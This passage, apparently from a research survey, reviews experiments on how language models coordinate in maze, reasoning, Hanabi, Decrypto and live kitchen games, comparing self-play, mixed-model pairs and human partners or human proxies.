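The researchers had o3 and gemini-2.5-flash regrade a sample of conversations between identical models. The averages hardly changed, but at least one of the two disagreed with gpt-4.1 on 29% of the conversations it had counted as successes. The averages are therefore more reliable than the grades of single conversations.

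### From solving alone to solving with a copy

Each model first worked alone, on 100 mazes with the full map and 100 with both half-maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did clearly worse when they had to combine the two halves. Each model then shared the task with a copy of itself in 100 conversations, and almost every model scored even lower.

The size of this loss varied widely. Paired with a copy of itself, gpt-5 scored 0.99, grok-3-mini 0.90 and o3 0.88, while grok-3 scored 0.41 and gpt-4.1-mini 0.39. Although gpt-4.1-mini can solve such mazes alone, two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of conversations, so nearly all of their score is credit for partial progress. The loss was especially large for *distilled* models, which developers train to imitate a larger model.

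The loss comes from dividing the task between two players who must tell each other what they see. Long conversations don't explain it, since most ended within 20 to 40 short messages and failed pairs rarely ran out of turns. Unfamiliar partners don't explain it either, because both players are the same model.

### Who opens the conversation

The published tables cover 33 mixed pairs. Averaged over which model opens, their scores are on average only about 0.01 above the midpoint of the two models' self-play scores. So when models can talk, mixing them makes little difference to their scores on average, at least among the pairs the researchers chose.

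Individual pairs differ a lot, as the results for gpt-4.1-mini show. Its own self-play score is 0.39.

| Partner | Partner's self-play | Partner opens | gpt-4.1-mini opens | Average | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
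| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| grok-3 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Every pair did better when gpt-4.1-mini's partner opened the conversation. When the partner was o3, 52% of conversations reached the goal if o3 opened and 31% if gpt-4.1-mini did.

A pair doesn't always score higher when the stronger model opens. O3 and gpt-4.1 scored 0.76 in both orders. Gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.77 when the stronger pro model opened and 0.85 when flash did, although the margins of error are wide. The researchers describe gemini-2.5-pro's messages as short, which works with a copy of itself but gives weaker partners too little information.

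### Ceilings and floors

A mixed pair generally scores no higher than its stronger model does in self-play. Only two pairs in the published tables beat that score by more than 0.02, and both include Claude Sonnet 4. With gemini-2.5-flash opening, Claude Sonnet 4 and gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.86 ± 0.05, compared with 0.76 ± 0.05 for two copies of gemini-2.5-flash. With gpt-4.1 opening, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-4.1 scored 0.61 ± 0.07, compared with 0.55 ± 0.04 for two copies of gpt-4.1. The researchers regard both results as within the margin of error. The advantage also disappears when Claude Sonnet 4 opens, with the pairs scoring 0.68 and 0.54.

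Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48. They sometimes kept asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. At other times they split up and explored the maze separately, which the rules didn't clearly forbid but the grading program counted as a failure. The model's self-play score is therefore too low to be a fair baseline.

A pair can score lower than its weaker model does in self-play. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini both do slightly better with their own copies than with each other. The drop is clearest for grok-3 and gpt-4.1-mini, which each score about 0.4 in self-play. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, the pair scored 0.16 and never reached the goal. Picking the worst of many pairs exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the margin of error for that score is only 0.07.

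*Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result outside games. Pairs of weak models got 52% of school mathematics problems right, while pairs of one strong and one weak model got 45%. On programming tasks, the figures were 40% and 36.5%. The researchers think the weak models couldn't follow the strong models' complicated guidance. However, the weak models were very small, with about one and three billion parameters, and the paper describes one model planning while the other solves. The paper's example is also unconvincing, because both pairs give the wrong area for an 8 by 5 cm rectangle. The strong-weak pair answers 25 and the weak-weak pair answers 64.

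### Family resemblance and disagreement

Gemini-2.5-flash-lite gained nothing from playing with gpt-4.1, a stronger model from another company, but did well with gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers take this as a sign of some affinity between models of the same family. Gemini-2.5-flash is also better at the maze than gpt-4.1, which accounts for part of the difference. But even compared with the midpoint between the two partners' own scores, gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.10 above it with gemini-2.5-flash and 0.10 below it with gpt-4.1.

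The table for gpt-4.1-mini shows the same pattern. It scored close to the midpoint or above it with the three other OpenAI models, and below it with the four models from other companies. Across all the published pairs except those with Claude Sonnet 4, pairs from one company average 0.02 above the midpoint and pairs from different companies average 0.05 below it. The effect is small and has clear exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, averaged 0.57 together, below their midpoint of 0.63.

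The researchers also measured how often models disagreed in 2,628 conversations from 53 pairings. Two language models marked the disagreements, which could be about facts (such as whether a cell is a wall), notation or strategy. After accounting for the models' strength and family, the odds of any disagreement were 0.60 times as high for identical pairs as for mixed ones. If mixed pairs disagreed in half their conversations, identical pairs would disagree in about 38%. Belonging to the same family had a weaker effect (odds ratio 0.83), which could easily be due to chance.

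Sharing a model seems to make disputes rarer, but when identical models did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over notation or strategy.

Fewer disagreements don't necessarily mean better play. In one conversation, grok-3-mini proposed a correct move and gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected. Grok-3-mini restated what both maps showed, and gemini-2.5-flash accepted the correction. In another, gemini-2.5-flash misread its own map, and gpt-4.1 went along with the mistake. A partner that objects more often would have helped there.

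### From a missing word to a wrong map

The two grok-3 copies that wrote coordinates in opposite orders show how an unclear message can disrupt the rest of a conversation. The first copy could see a path at (1,2), meaning row 1, column 2. Its partner put the column first, so it looked at row 2, column 1, where its own map had a wall. The two then appeared to disagree about the maze because they were using different notation. The first copy added to the confusion by also calling (2,1) a path, though that cell was hidden on its map.

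O3 usually avoids this problem in its first message. It sets out a coordinate system, gives its starting position, asks for the missing information and proposes what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini explains what the map symbols mean but doesn't propose a way to name positions.

The second speaker tends to copy the first one's style, which helps explain why it matters which model speaks first. After a vague opening from gpt-4.1-mini, o3 still proposed coordinates but no longer tried to establish the whole map, and played one step at a time. After a clear opening from o3, gpt-4.1-mini adopted o3's row-and-column system.

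To test this more broadly, the researchers scored how well each pair established common ground. Each model earned up to three points, for confirming the start and goal, sharing its map and trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the beginning, or one if it merged them gradually. Dividing the total by eight gives a score between 0 and 1.

Across the 53 pairings, this score correlated strongly with success in the maze (r = 0.69). Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for pairs that didn't, but planning ahead was linked to better results only in pairs that had established common ground. This makes sense because a model given only half the maze can only guess at the rest of the route. The researchers adjusted for model strength and family, but the data are observational, so better models may simply do all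 of these things more often.

### Relay inference

*Relay inference* gives more direct evidence that the opening matters. A strong model starts the conversation with a weak one, and after a few turns another copy of the weak model replaces the strong one and continues the same conversation. The researchers made the switch after two, four, six or eight turns and ran at least 100 conversations for each combination of models and switching point.

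A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. At that point o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't tell them the route. Instead, it set the coordinates and the starting position, so the weak models had the easier job of following them.

When two weak models started the conversation and o3 then replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the two had already talked. The researchers suggest that o3 imitated the poor style already in the conversation.

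Developers may therefore benefit from using an expensive model for one message and a cheap one for the rest. A fixed opening that specifies the coordinates and asks for the partner's map might have much the same effect and cost even less.

### Beyond mazes

Sun and colleagues tested whether the loss is limited to mazes. Their 32 tasks involve finding routes, answering questions about relationships, or satisfying constraints. In one relationship task, each model is given half the parent-child links in a family tree, so identifying someone's grandparent may require a link from each model. In one constraint task, the models must schedule meetings, and each is given the availability of half the participants.

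The researchers tested 11 models from seven companies, with 50 runs of each model on each task. A language model extracted the final answer from each conversation, and a program scored it from 0 to 1. The table shows averages across all 11 models.

| Setting | Routes | Relationships | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, complete information | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One model, both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
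| Two copies, one partial view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A single model lost little when it had to combine the two views. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appeared only when two copies had to exchange the information. The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo score, and the strongest lost much less. On constraint tasks, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one model alone.

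The coordinate problem also recurred. In a street-map task, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a combined map before its partner had given it any usable positions. The copy had swapped the rows and columns of its own walls. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so they agreed on a route based on the swapped walls.

For mixed pairs, Sun and colleagues tested three strong models, each with the much weaker gpt-4.1-nano, in both speaking orders.

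| Strong model | Its self-play | Strong model opens | gpt-4.1-nano opens | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| gpt-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The paper defines the single-model scores as self-play in the main text but as solo performance in an appendix. Self-play is the more likely definition, because gpt-5 scored 0.99 when playing alone in a separate check.

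All three pairs scored well above the midpoint but 0.08 to 0.20 below the strong model's self-play score. The midpoint may be too low a baseline, because in many of these tasks a strong model could collect its partner's information and do most of the reasoning itself.

Mixing families made no visible difference to the loss. Gpt-5 and gpt-4.1-nano both come from OpenAI, yet of the three pairs, they had the smallest advantage over the midpoint. The experiment had only one same-family pair and used the same weak partner throughout, so it couldn't have detected a modest family effect and doesn't contradict the one seen in the mazes.

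The speaking order also mattered much less here, and gpt-5 did better when its weak partner opened. The averages cover 32 tasks, so they could hide large effects in a few of them. The difference may also be partly due to the maze rules, which required both models to approve every step and so made a poor opening more harmful.

Mixed pairs asked each other more questions than identical pairs did in the route and relationship tasks. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested models on a bomb-defusal video game where one player sees the bomb and the other reads the manual. Here too, models spent more of the game communicating when their partner was a different model. We can't tell whether this helped, because no pair defused a bomb in real time.

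### A prompt that makes partners check

Sun and colleagues traced failed conversations to four omissions. Models made claims that neither partner's information supported, failed to ask for missing facts, didn't combine the two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. The researchers then added one rule to the prompt for each:

- Give the source of every factual claim.
- Ask your partner a specific question in your second message.
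- Write out the combined information before proposing an answer.
- Redo your partner's reasoning before the conversation ends.

With all four rules, identical pairs scored 0.08 higher, which recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. Conversations had fewer turns but about 43% more text. An appendix gives an average rise about half as large, from 0.402 to 0.439 across 31 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

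Removing the last rule, about checking a partner's work, cut the recovery to about 10%, an amount that could be due to chance. Removing the rule about combined information hardly changed the recovery. Checking a partner's work therefore seems to matter most overall, although the most useful rule varied between groups of tasks.

These results come from pairs of copies of the same model, both given the same instructions. Some of the rules also require a model to reject a proposal if its partner hasn't followed them. A partner built by another developer wouldn't have those rules in its instructions, and the pair might waste turns arguing over procedure.

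### Why this says little about silent games

A pair can do well in these tasks without sharing any convention beyond ordinary English, because either model can explain the notation it wants to use. In Cat and Dog, Alice can't tell Bob what the light means, and she loses 5 points if she removes the wall to make the answer clear. Sending a clear message in the maze takes only time, so the maze doesn't test whether a model can predict how a silent partner will read a signal, or whether it will give up points to avoid being misread.

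Failure in the maze doesn't predict failure in a silent game either. A model that doesn't share its map could still take the safe option in Cat and Dog, as the fairly small Qwen3-14B nearly always did.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the two abilities differed widely. Its copies averaged 0.80 in Sun and colleagues' conversations. In Shirnin and Kudelya's word game, they almost always succeeded when the sender could openly name the target but usually failed when the sender had to hide the signal, partly because some answers were cut off.

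## Human partners and programs that imitate them

Most of the language models described so far played with other models or with trained agents. To test how well a model plays with people, researchers can recruit human players or use a human proxy, a program that imitates them. A proxy can play thousands of games in a consistent way, so the scores are precise and repeatable. But it imitates one particular group of players, and its designers have to show that the imitation is good. Games with real people don't require an imitation, but they take time to run, so the samples are small.

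### Building a Hanabi player from human games

For their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for human Hanabi players, two for teams of two and two for teams of three. They used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where experienced players meet. The human teams averaged about 23 points out of 25.

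All these players follow the *H-Group conventions*, a published collection of rules for giving and reading hints. One rule concerns the *chop*, the rightmost card in a player's hand that no hint has pointed out. If a hint points out several new cards and one of them is the chop, the hint is about that card. Otherwise it is about the leftmost new card. A newcomer who receives such a hint could easily play the wrong card. The proxies therefore represent hobbyists who share detailed conventions, not people in general.

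The researchers first trained a network to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen so far. Programs that only imitate are brittle because one mistake can lead to a position that good players rarely reach, so the program has hardly seen it. In self-play, the imitators lost all their lives in about 15% of two-player games and 71% of three-player games.

A second stage let the imitators practise with their own copies, which could have produced a private code. To prevent this, the training minimised

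(1 − λ) × the usual self-play loss + λ × the distance from the imitator's choices,

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The finished proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of self-play games. They averaged about 23 points in pairs and 21 in teams of three.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. In human games that the network had not seen, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the original imitators. The three-player proxies matched 43% and 44% of moves, down from about 51%. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, so we wouldn't expect a perfect match. The proxies also gave hints about as often as the human players and had about as much information on the cards they played. A similar two-player agent trained with λ set to zero still scored well with itself, but it predicted only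 33% of human moves and cooperated poorly with the imitator.

These checks show that the proxies resemble H-Group players playing with each other. They give less evidence of how such players would treat a stranger who doesn't know the conventions. A person might notice the stranger's unfamiliarity after a few turns and switch to simpler hints. The proxies take their partner's earlier moves into account, but they learned from games in which everyone knew the conventions. The researchers leave a test with live people to future work.

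### DeepSeek-R1's results

The challenge also includes a text agent, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One version of its prompt contained the rules and the current state of the game, and the other added a written summary of the beginner-level H-Group conventions. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games because of the cost, while the trained agents played 1,000 for each team size.

| Player paired with the proxies | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
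|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Agent trained with an imitator as its partner | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Ordinary self-play agent | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Imitator trained on the small public dataset | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
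| The human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

The mean was 9.91 but the median was 0 because a team that loses all three lives scores zero. The median shows that this happened in at least half of the games, so the rest must have averaged at least about 20. The pair therefore usually either failed completely or played well, and scores near 10 were probably rare. Since the maximum score is 25, the pair must have survived in at least about 40% of games.

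If DeepSeek-R1 also averaged about 20 in the games it survived without the written conventions, it survived about 27% of games without them, compared with about half with them. This would mean the conventions helped mainly by preventing fatal mistakes.

These averages would be higher under the rule that Ramesh and colleagues used, which lets a team keep its points. They measured 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player self-play with a simple prompt. This is nearly 9 points above its 5.43 with the human-like partner, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the partner because the prompt and the scoring rule also changed. The leaderboard has no self-play score for DeepSeek-R1, so we can't calculate a midpoint.

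The 4.5-point gain from the written conventions is probably real. If each average covers 100 games and most scores are either 0 or about 20, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. The gain shows that some of the failures came from not knowing the partner's conventions, and that a few pages of text can partly fix this. A developer who knows which community a model will play with should put that community's conventions in the prompt.

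However, unfamiliar conventions can't fully explain DeepSeek-R1's losses. The off-belief learning agent had seen neither human games nor the written conventions, and it averaged 21.04 with the same proxies. DeepSeek-R1 still lost at least half its two-player games when its prompt described the conventions. The proxies may have used more advanced conventions than those in the prompt, or the model may have applied the conventions badly. It also saw only the current state and the latest moves, so it couldn't review the context of its partner's earlier hints.

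The three-player prompt printed in the paper's appendix describes 3 hint tokens and 8 lives, when the game actually has 8 hint tokens and 3 lives. The prompt later warns that the game ends when "all three" lives are lost, and the description of each turn shows the true count. If the researchers used this wording, a model that trusted the first number might have taken more risks and played worse.

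In teams of three, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average of the agents that met the challenge's limit on human data, but its lead of 0.6 points over the next best could easily be due to chance. No off-belief learning agent was available for that team size. The written conventions made almost no difference in these teams, perhaps partly because clashing conventions do less damage in a larger team. Two of the three players are always of the same kind, whether the tested agent fills one seat or two.

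Scores also depend on which proxy researchers choose. The fourth level of off-belief learning scored 16.76 with Hu and colleagues' human proxy, more than 4 points below its score here. A score with one proxy is therefore a poor estimate of a model's score with people in general.

### Decrypto and its eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a game in which, unlike in Hanabi, a hint can be too obvious because an opponent is listening.

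Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits, for example 2-3-4, and gives one public hint for each digit. She might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob tries to work out the code, and so does Eve, who doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then learns the correct code, so Eve finds out that "bass" belonged to number 2. If Alice later hints "saxophone", Eve can guess that it belongs to the same number.

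Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice. They win if they survive eight turns. A good hint therefore has to rely on something Bob knows and Eve doesn't. The game resembles the word game by Shirnin and Kudelya, where the sender had to hide its signal from outsiders, but here Eve learns from every turn.

Eve also changes how Bob should interpret a hint. In Lupu and colleagues' analysis, the probability that Bob should give to code m after hearing hints u is proportional to

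P_literal(m | u)^a × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^b.

The first factor measures how well the code fits the literal meaning of the hints. The second measures how unlikely Eve is to guess it. The exponents a and b reflect how much a misunderstanding or an interception, respectively, would hurt the team on that turn. If two codes fit the hints equally well, Bob should prefer the one that Eve is less likely to guess, because Alice would have avoided hints that gave her code away. This requires him to reason about what Alice believes about Eve. On the last turn, if Eve has not yet guessed a code, the team can't lose the game from one interception, so b is zero and Bob can ignore her.

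### Pairing different models in Decrypto

The researchers first built two simple programs that measure how closely words are related, one using a table of similarities called GloVe and the other a table called Word2Vec. A program playing Alice picks a hint at random from the K words closest to the keyword, and a program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword.

Two copies of the same program never misinterpret each other's hints, because they use the same table. Two different programs also play well together when K is small, because their tables mostly agree on which words are most closely related. As K grows, the tables disagree more often. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest hint for "fire" in GloVe's table but isn't among the closest thousand in Word2Vec's. With K above 128, most games between the two programs ended in misunderstandings.

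Lupu and colleagues found no such gap between self-play and cross-play among language models. They ran 32 games for each pairing, with three random seeds and Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. Results depended most on which model played Bob, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1-8B, misunderstood the most hints. Pairs of a language model and a word-table program did much worse than pairs of language models, even though K was only 16.

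This fits the idea that language models associate words in similar ways because they learned from similar text. It also means that the models gained nothing from playing with a copy. However, when Llama 3.1-70B played with itself, Eve was another copy, so any associations that only copies share might have helped her too.

Prompt wording had little effect here, unlike in Cat and Dog. The researchers tried 625 prompt combinations with the two Llama models, and model size predicted game length much better than the prompt did.

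### Reading hints written by people

To compare models with people, the researchers recorded ten games in which Alice and Bob were human and Eve was Llama 3.1-70B. They then replayed the games with a model as Bob, giving it Alice's recorded hints and leaving Eve's guesses unchanged. The table shows averages over three replays of the ten games. Since two misunderstandings end a game, ten games can have at most 20 misunderstandings.

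| Bob | Misunderstandings in ten games | Games won | Average turns survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 11 | 40% | 6.90 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.53 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 0% | 4.43 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 0% | 3.00 |

Most models understood the human hints much less well than the human partners did. Claude 3.7 misunderstood them only slightly more often than the humans did. The humans won four of ten games and Claude 3.7 won five of thirty replays of those games, so its lower win rate may be due to chance.

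DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the strongest of the language models when they played with and against each other, but it understood human hints less well than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B. A model that is a good partner for other models can therefore be a relatively poor one for people, which tests using only models would not reveal.

No person played with a model in these tests. Alice chose each hint for a human Bob whose earlier guesses she had seen. With a model in his place, she might have noticed its mistakes and hinted more plainly. The replays also only tested models on hints written by humans, so they don't show how well people would understand a model's hints.

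The researchers used the same recordings to test models as Eve. The human teams won 47% of the replays against Llama 3.1-70B, compared with 40% of the original games against the same model, which suggests how much these small samples vary. Against DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, they won 20%. The paper's text gives 33% for the strongest opponents, which doesn't match its table. With either figure, the same human pair's win rate can vary greatly depending on which model plays Eve, so a fair comparison of partners has to use the same Eve.

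### Confusing one's own knowledge with another player's

The researchers also had a model give hints as Alice and then predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but most of the models predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn, including the first, when she can only guess at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve doesn't know the keywords didn't help. Llama 3.1-70B was the exception, although it was less accurate than other models at predicting Eve's exact guess.

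The models in Decrypto seem to act as if Eve had their private knowledge. In Cat and Dog, a model often assumed that its partner would find its private code obvious. These errors look similar, but we can't tell whether they have the same cause. The Decrypto models also failed to act on their own predictions. When a model playing Alice expected Eve to guess the code, it should have chosen a different hint.

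Lupu and colleagues also tested how well models represent mistaken beliefs. They revealed the keywords to Eve and asked what she had previously thought they were, or what a second eavesdropper would have thought. Most models recognised that the earlier belief would have been wrong. But at most 10% of their answers matched the four words they had actually guessed, which suggests they had no stable belief about the keywords to begin with.

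### Cooking with live partners

Kitchen studies come closer to ordinary cooperation because a person and a model play together. They also expose the problem of slow model responses, which proxies can hide. Agashe and colleagues' simulation could pause while GPT-4-turbo chose its next action, but with a live partner, the person keeps moving and soup burns while the model decides.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, divided the work of a real-time agent between two language models and ordinary code. GPT-3.5 interprets what the person says and tracks whether the agent has done it. Llama2-13B, which is smaller and faster, chooses tasks such as chopping lettuce, and the code carries them out. People could type or speak to the agent. If someone asked for chopped tomatoes and later said "one more", GPT-3.5 had to infer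 the meaning from the earlier request.

Sixty volunteers took part, 15 in each of four kitchens. Each volunteer played with the full agent and with two simpler versions, one without the fast model and one without the slow model. They had at least one practice round with each agent before the scored game, so the scored game wasn't strictly a first meeting. A finished order earned 15 to 20 points.

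| Kitchen | Slow model only | Fast model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 81 | 93 | 114 |
| Bottleneck | 102 | 104 | 130 |
| Partition | 33 | 58 | 100 |
| Quick | 61 | 71 | 117 |

The full agent gained most in the Quick kitchen, where orders come faster, and in Partition, where a wall separates the two cooks and neither can finish an order alone. In a separate test, the full agent took an average of 1.1 seconds to choose a task after a command, compared with 2.3 seconds for the version with only the fast model and 4.2 seconds for the version with only the slow model. Players in this game make about three moves per second, so a person could make a dozen moves in the time the slow-only version took to choose one task. Only 27% of the slow-only version's attempts to serve a soup were useful, compared with all of the full agent's.

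The volunteers preferred the faster partner too. In the scored games, the share who preferred the full agent to the slowest version was 50 percentage points larger than the share with the opposite preference. But the agents differed in more than delay. The version with only the slow model also lacked a filter that steered the others away from poor tasks, and the version with only the fast model couldn't tell when it had finished what the person had asked for. The study therefore shows that the combination works, but it doesn't measure how much speed alone contributed.

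### When inferring the partner's habits helps

A second live study, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework for Real-time Simultaneous Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the fast decisions to ordinary code. Its agent, DPT-Agent, uses a rule-based program to switch between tasks without waiting for the language model. Meanwhile, the model reviews the game so far, describes the partner's habits in writing and sometimes changes the program's rules. The agent has to adapt to the person without instructions.

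Tests without people show why such a division might be necessary. When language models chose every task in a kitchen game with burger orders, small models answered quickly but chose badly, while some stronger ones answered so slowly that they missed orders and lost points. All of them did worse than the rule-based program alone.

The researchers recruited 71 university students and kept the data from 68. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, in random order. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini and had a fast rule-based program. Two used the standard scaffolds ReAct and Reflexion, which prompt a model to reason about its actions. The other two were DPT-Agent and a version of it without the part that infers the partner's habits. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

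| Agent | New Counter Circuit, 36 students | New Asymmetric Advantages, 32 students |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99 ± 10 | 115 ± 9 |
| Reflexion | 98 ± 7 | 120 ± 11 |
| DPT-Agent without inference about the partner | 103 ± 7 | 152 ± 8 |
| DPT-Agent | 112 ± 5 | 161 ± 8 |

In the second kitchen, both versions of DPT-Agent clearly beat the standard scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues credit this to letting the model reflect on its strategy while the program keeps working. They also report a significant improvement from inferring the partner's habits, but the evidence for that is weaker. Inferring habits added 8 or 9 points in each kitchen, about one standard error of the difference if we treat the groups as independent. The same students played with every agent, so comparing each student's scores across agents might give a clearer answer.

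The students ranked the full agent highest in the first kitchen, for both cooperation and overall preference. In the second, they ranked the version without inference highest on both, although it scored slightly lower. That version also contributed a little more of the work in the second kitchen, and the researchers suggest that people may like partners who do more. The preference was slight, however. With four points for first place and one for last, 32 students gave the version without inference 95 points and the full agent 89.

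### Artificial partners and people compared

The study of DPT-Agent also used artificial partners, simple programs that could each do only one job, such as preparing beef, and didn't imitate people. With these partners in the first kitchen, GPT-4o-mini scored 53 points as DPT-Agent and −7 with ReAct, a difference of 60. With students in the same kitchen, the difference was only 12. Unlike these programs, a capable person can take over jobs that a weak partner neglects. But the researchers had also given ReAct a fast rule-based program for the games with students, so the change of partner explains only part of why the difference was smaller.

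For Hanabi, we can compare proxies with people only as partners for trained agents. Other-Play outscored ordinary self-play agents by 6.6 points with Hu and colleagues' board-game club members, 7.7 with the researchers' proxy and 3.8 with the newer H-Group proxies. The self-play agents and scoring rules varied, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the order was the same each time. Proxies may therefore be useful for ranking training methods even when they don't predict people's scores.

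It is not known whether human proxies rank language models correctly. None of these four studies paired a language model with both live people and human proxies in the same game. The Hint-Guess results don't settle the question, because the text agents matched earlier human scores without playing with people.

The models tested are also old. The live kitchen games used GPT-3.5, Llama2-13B and GPT-4o-mini, and the newest models in the Hanabi and Decrypto tests were DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7. The results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would interpret an experienced player's hints, or whether they could respond fast enough to play a live kitchen game with one.
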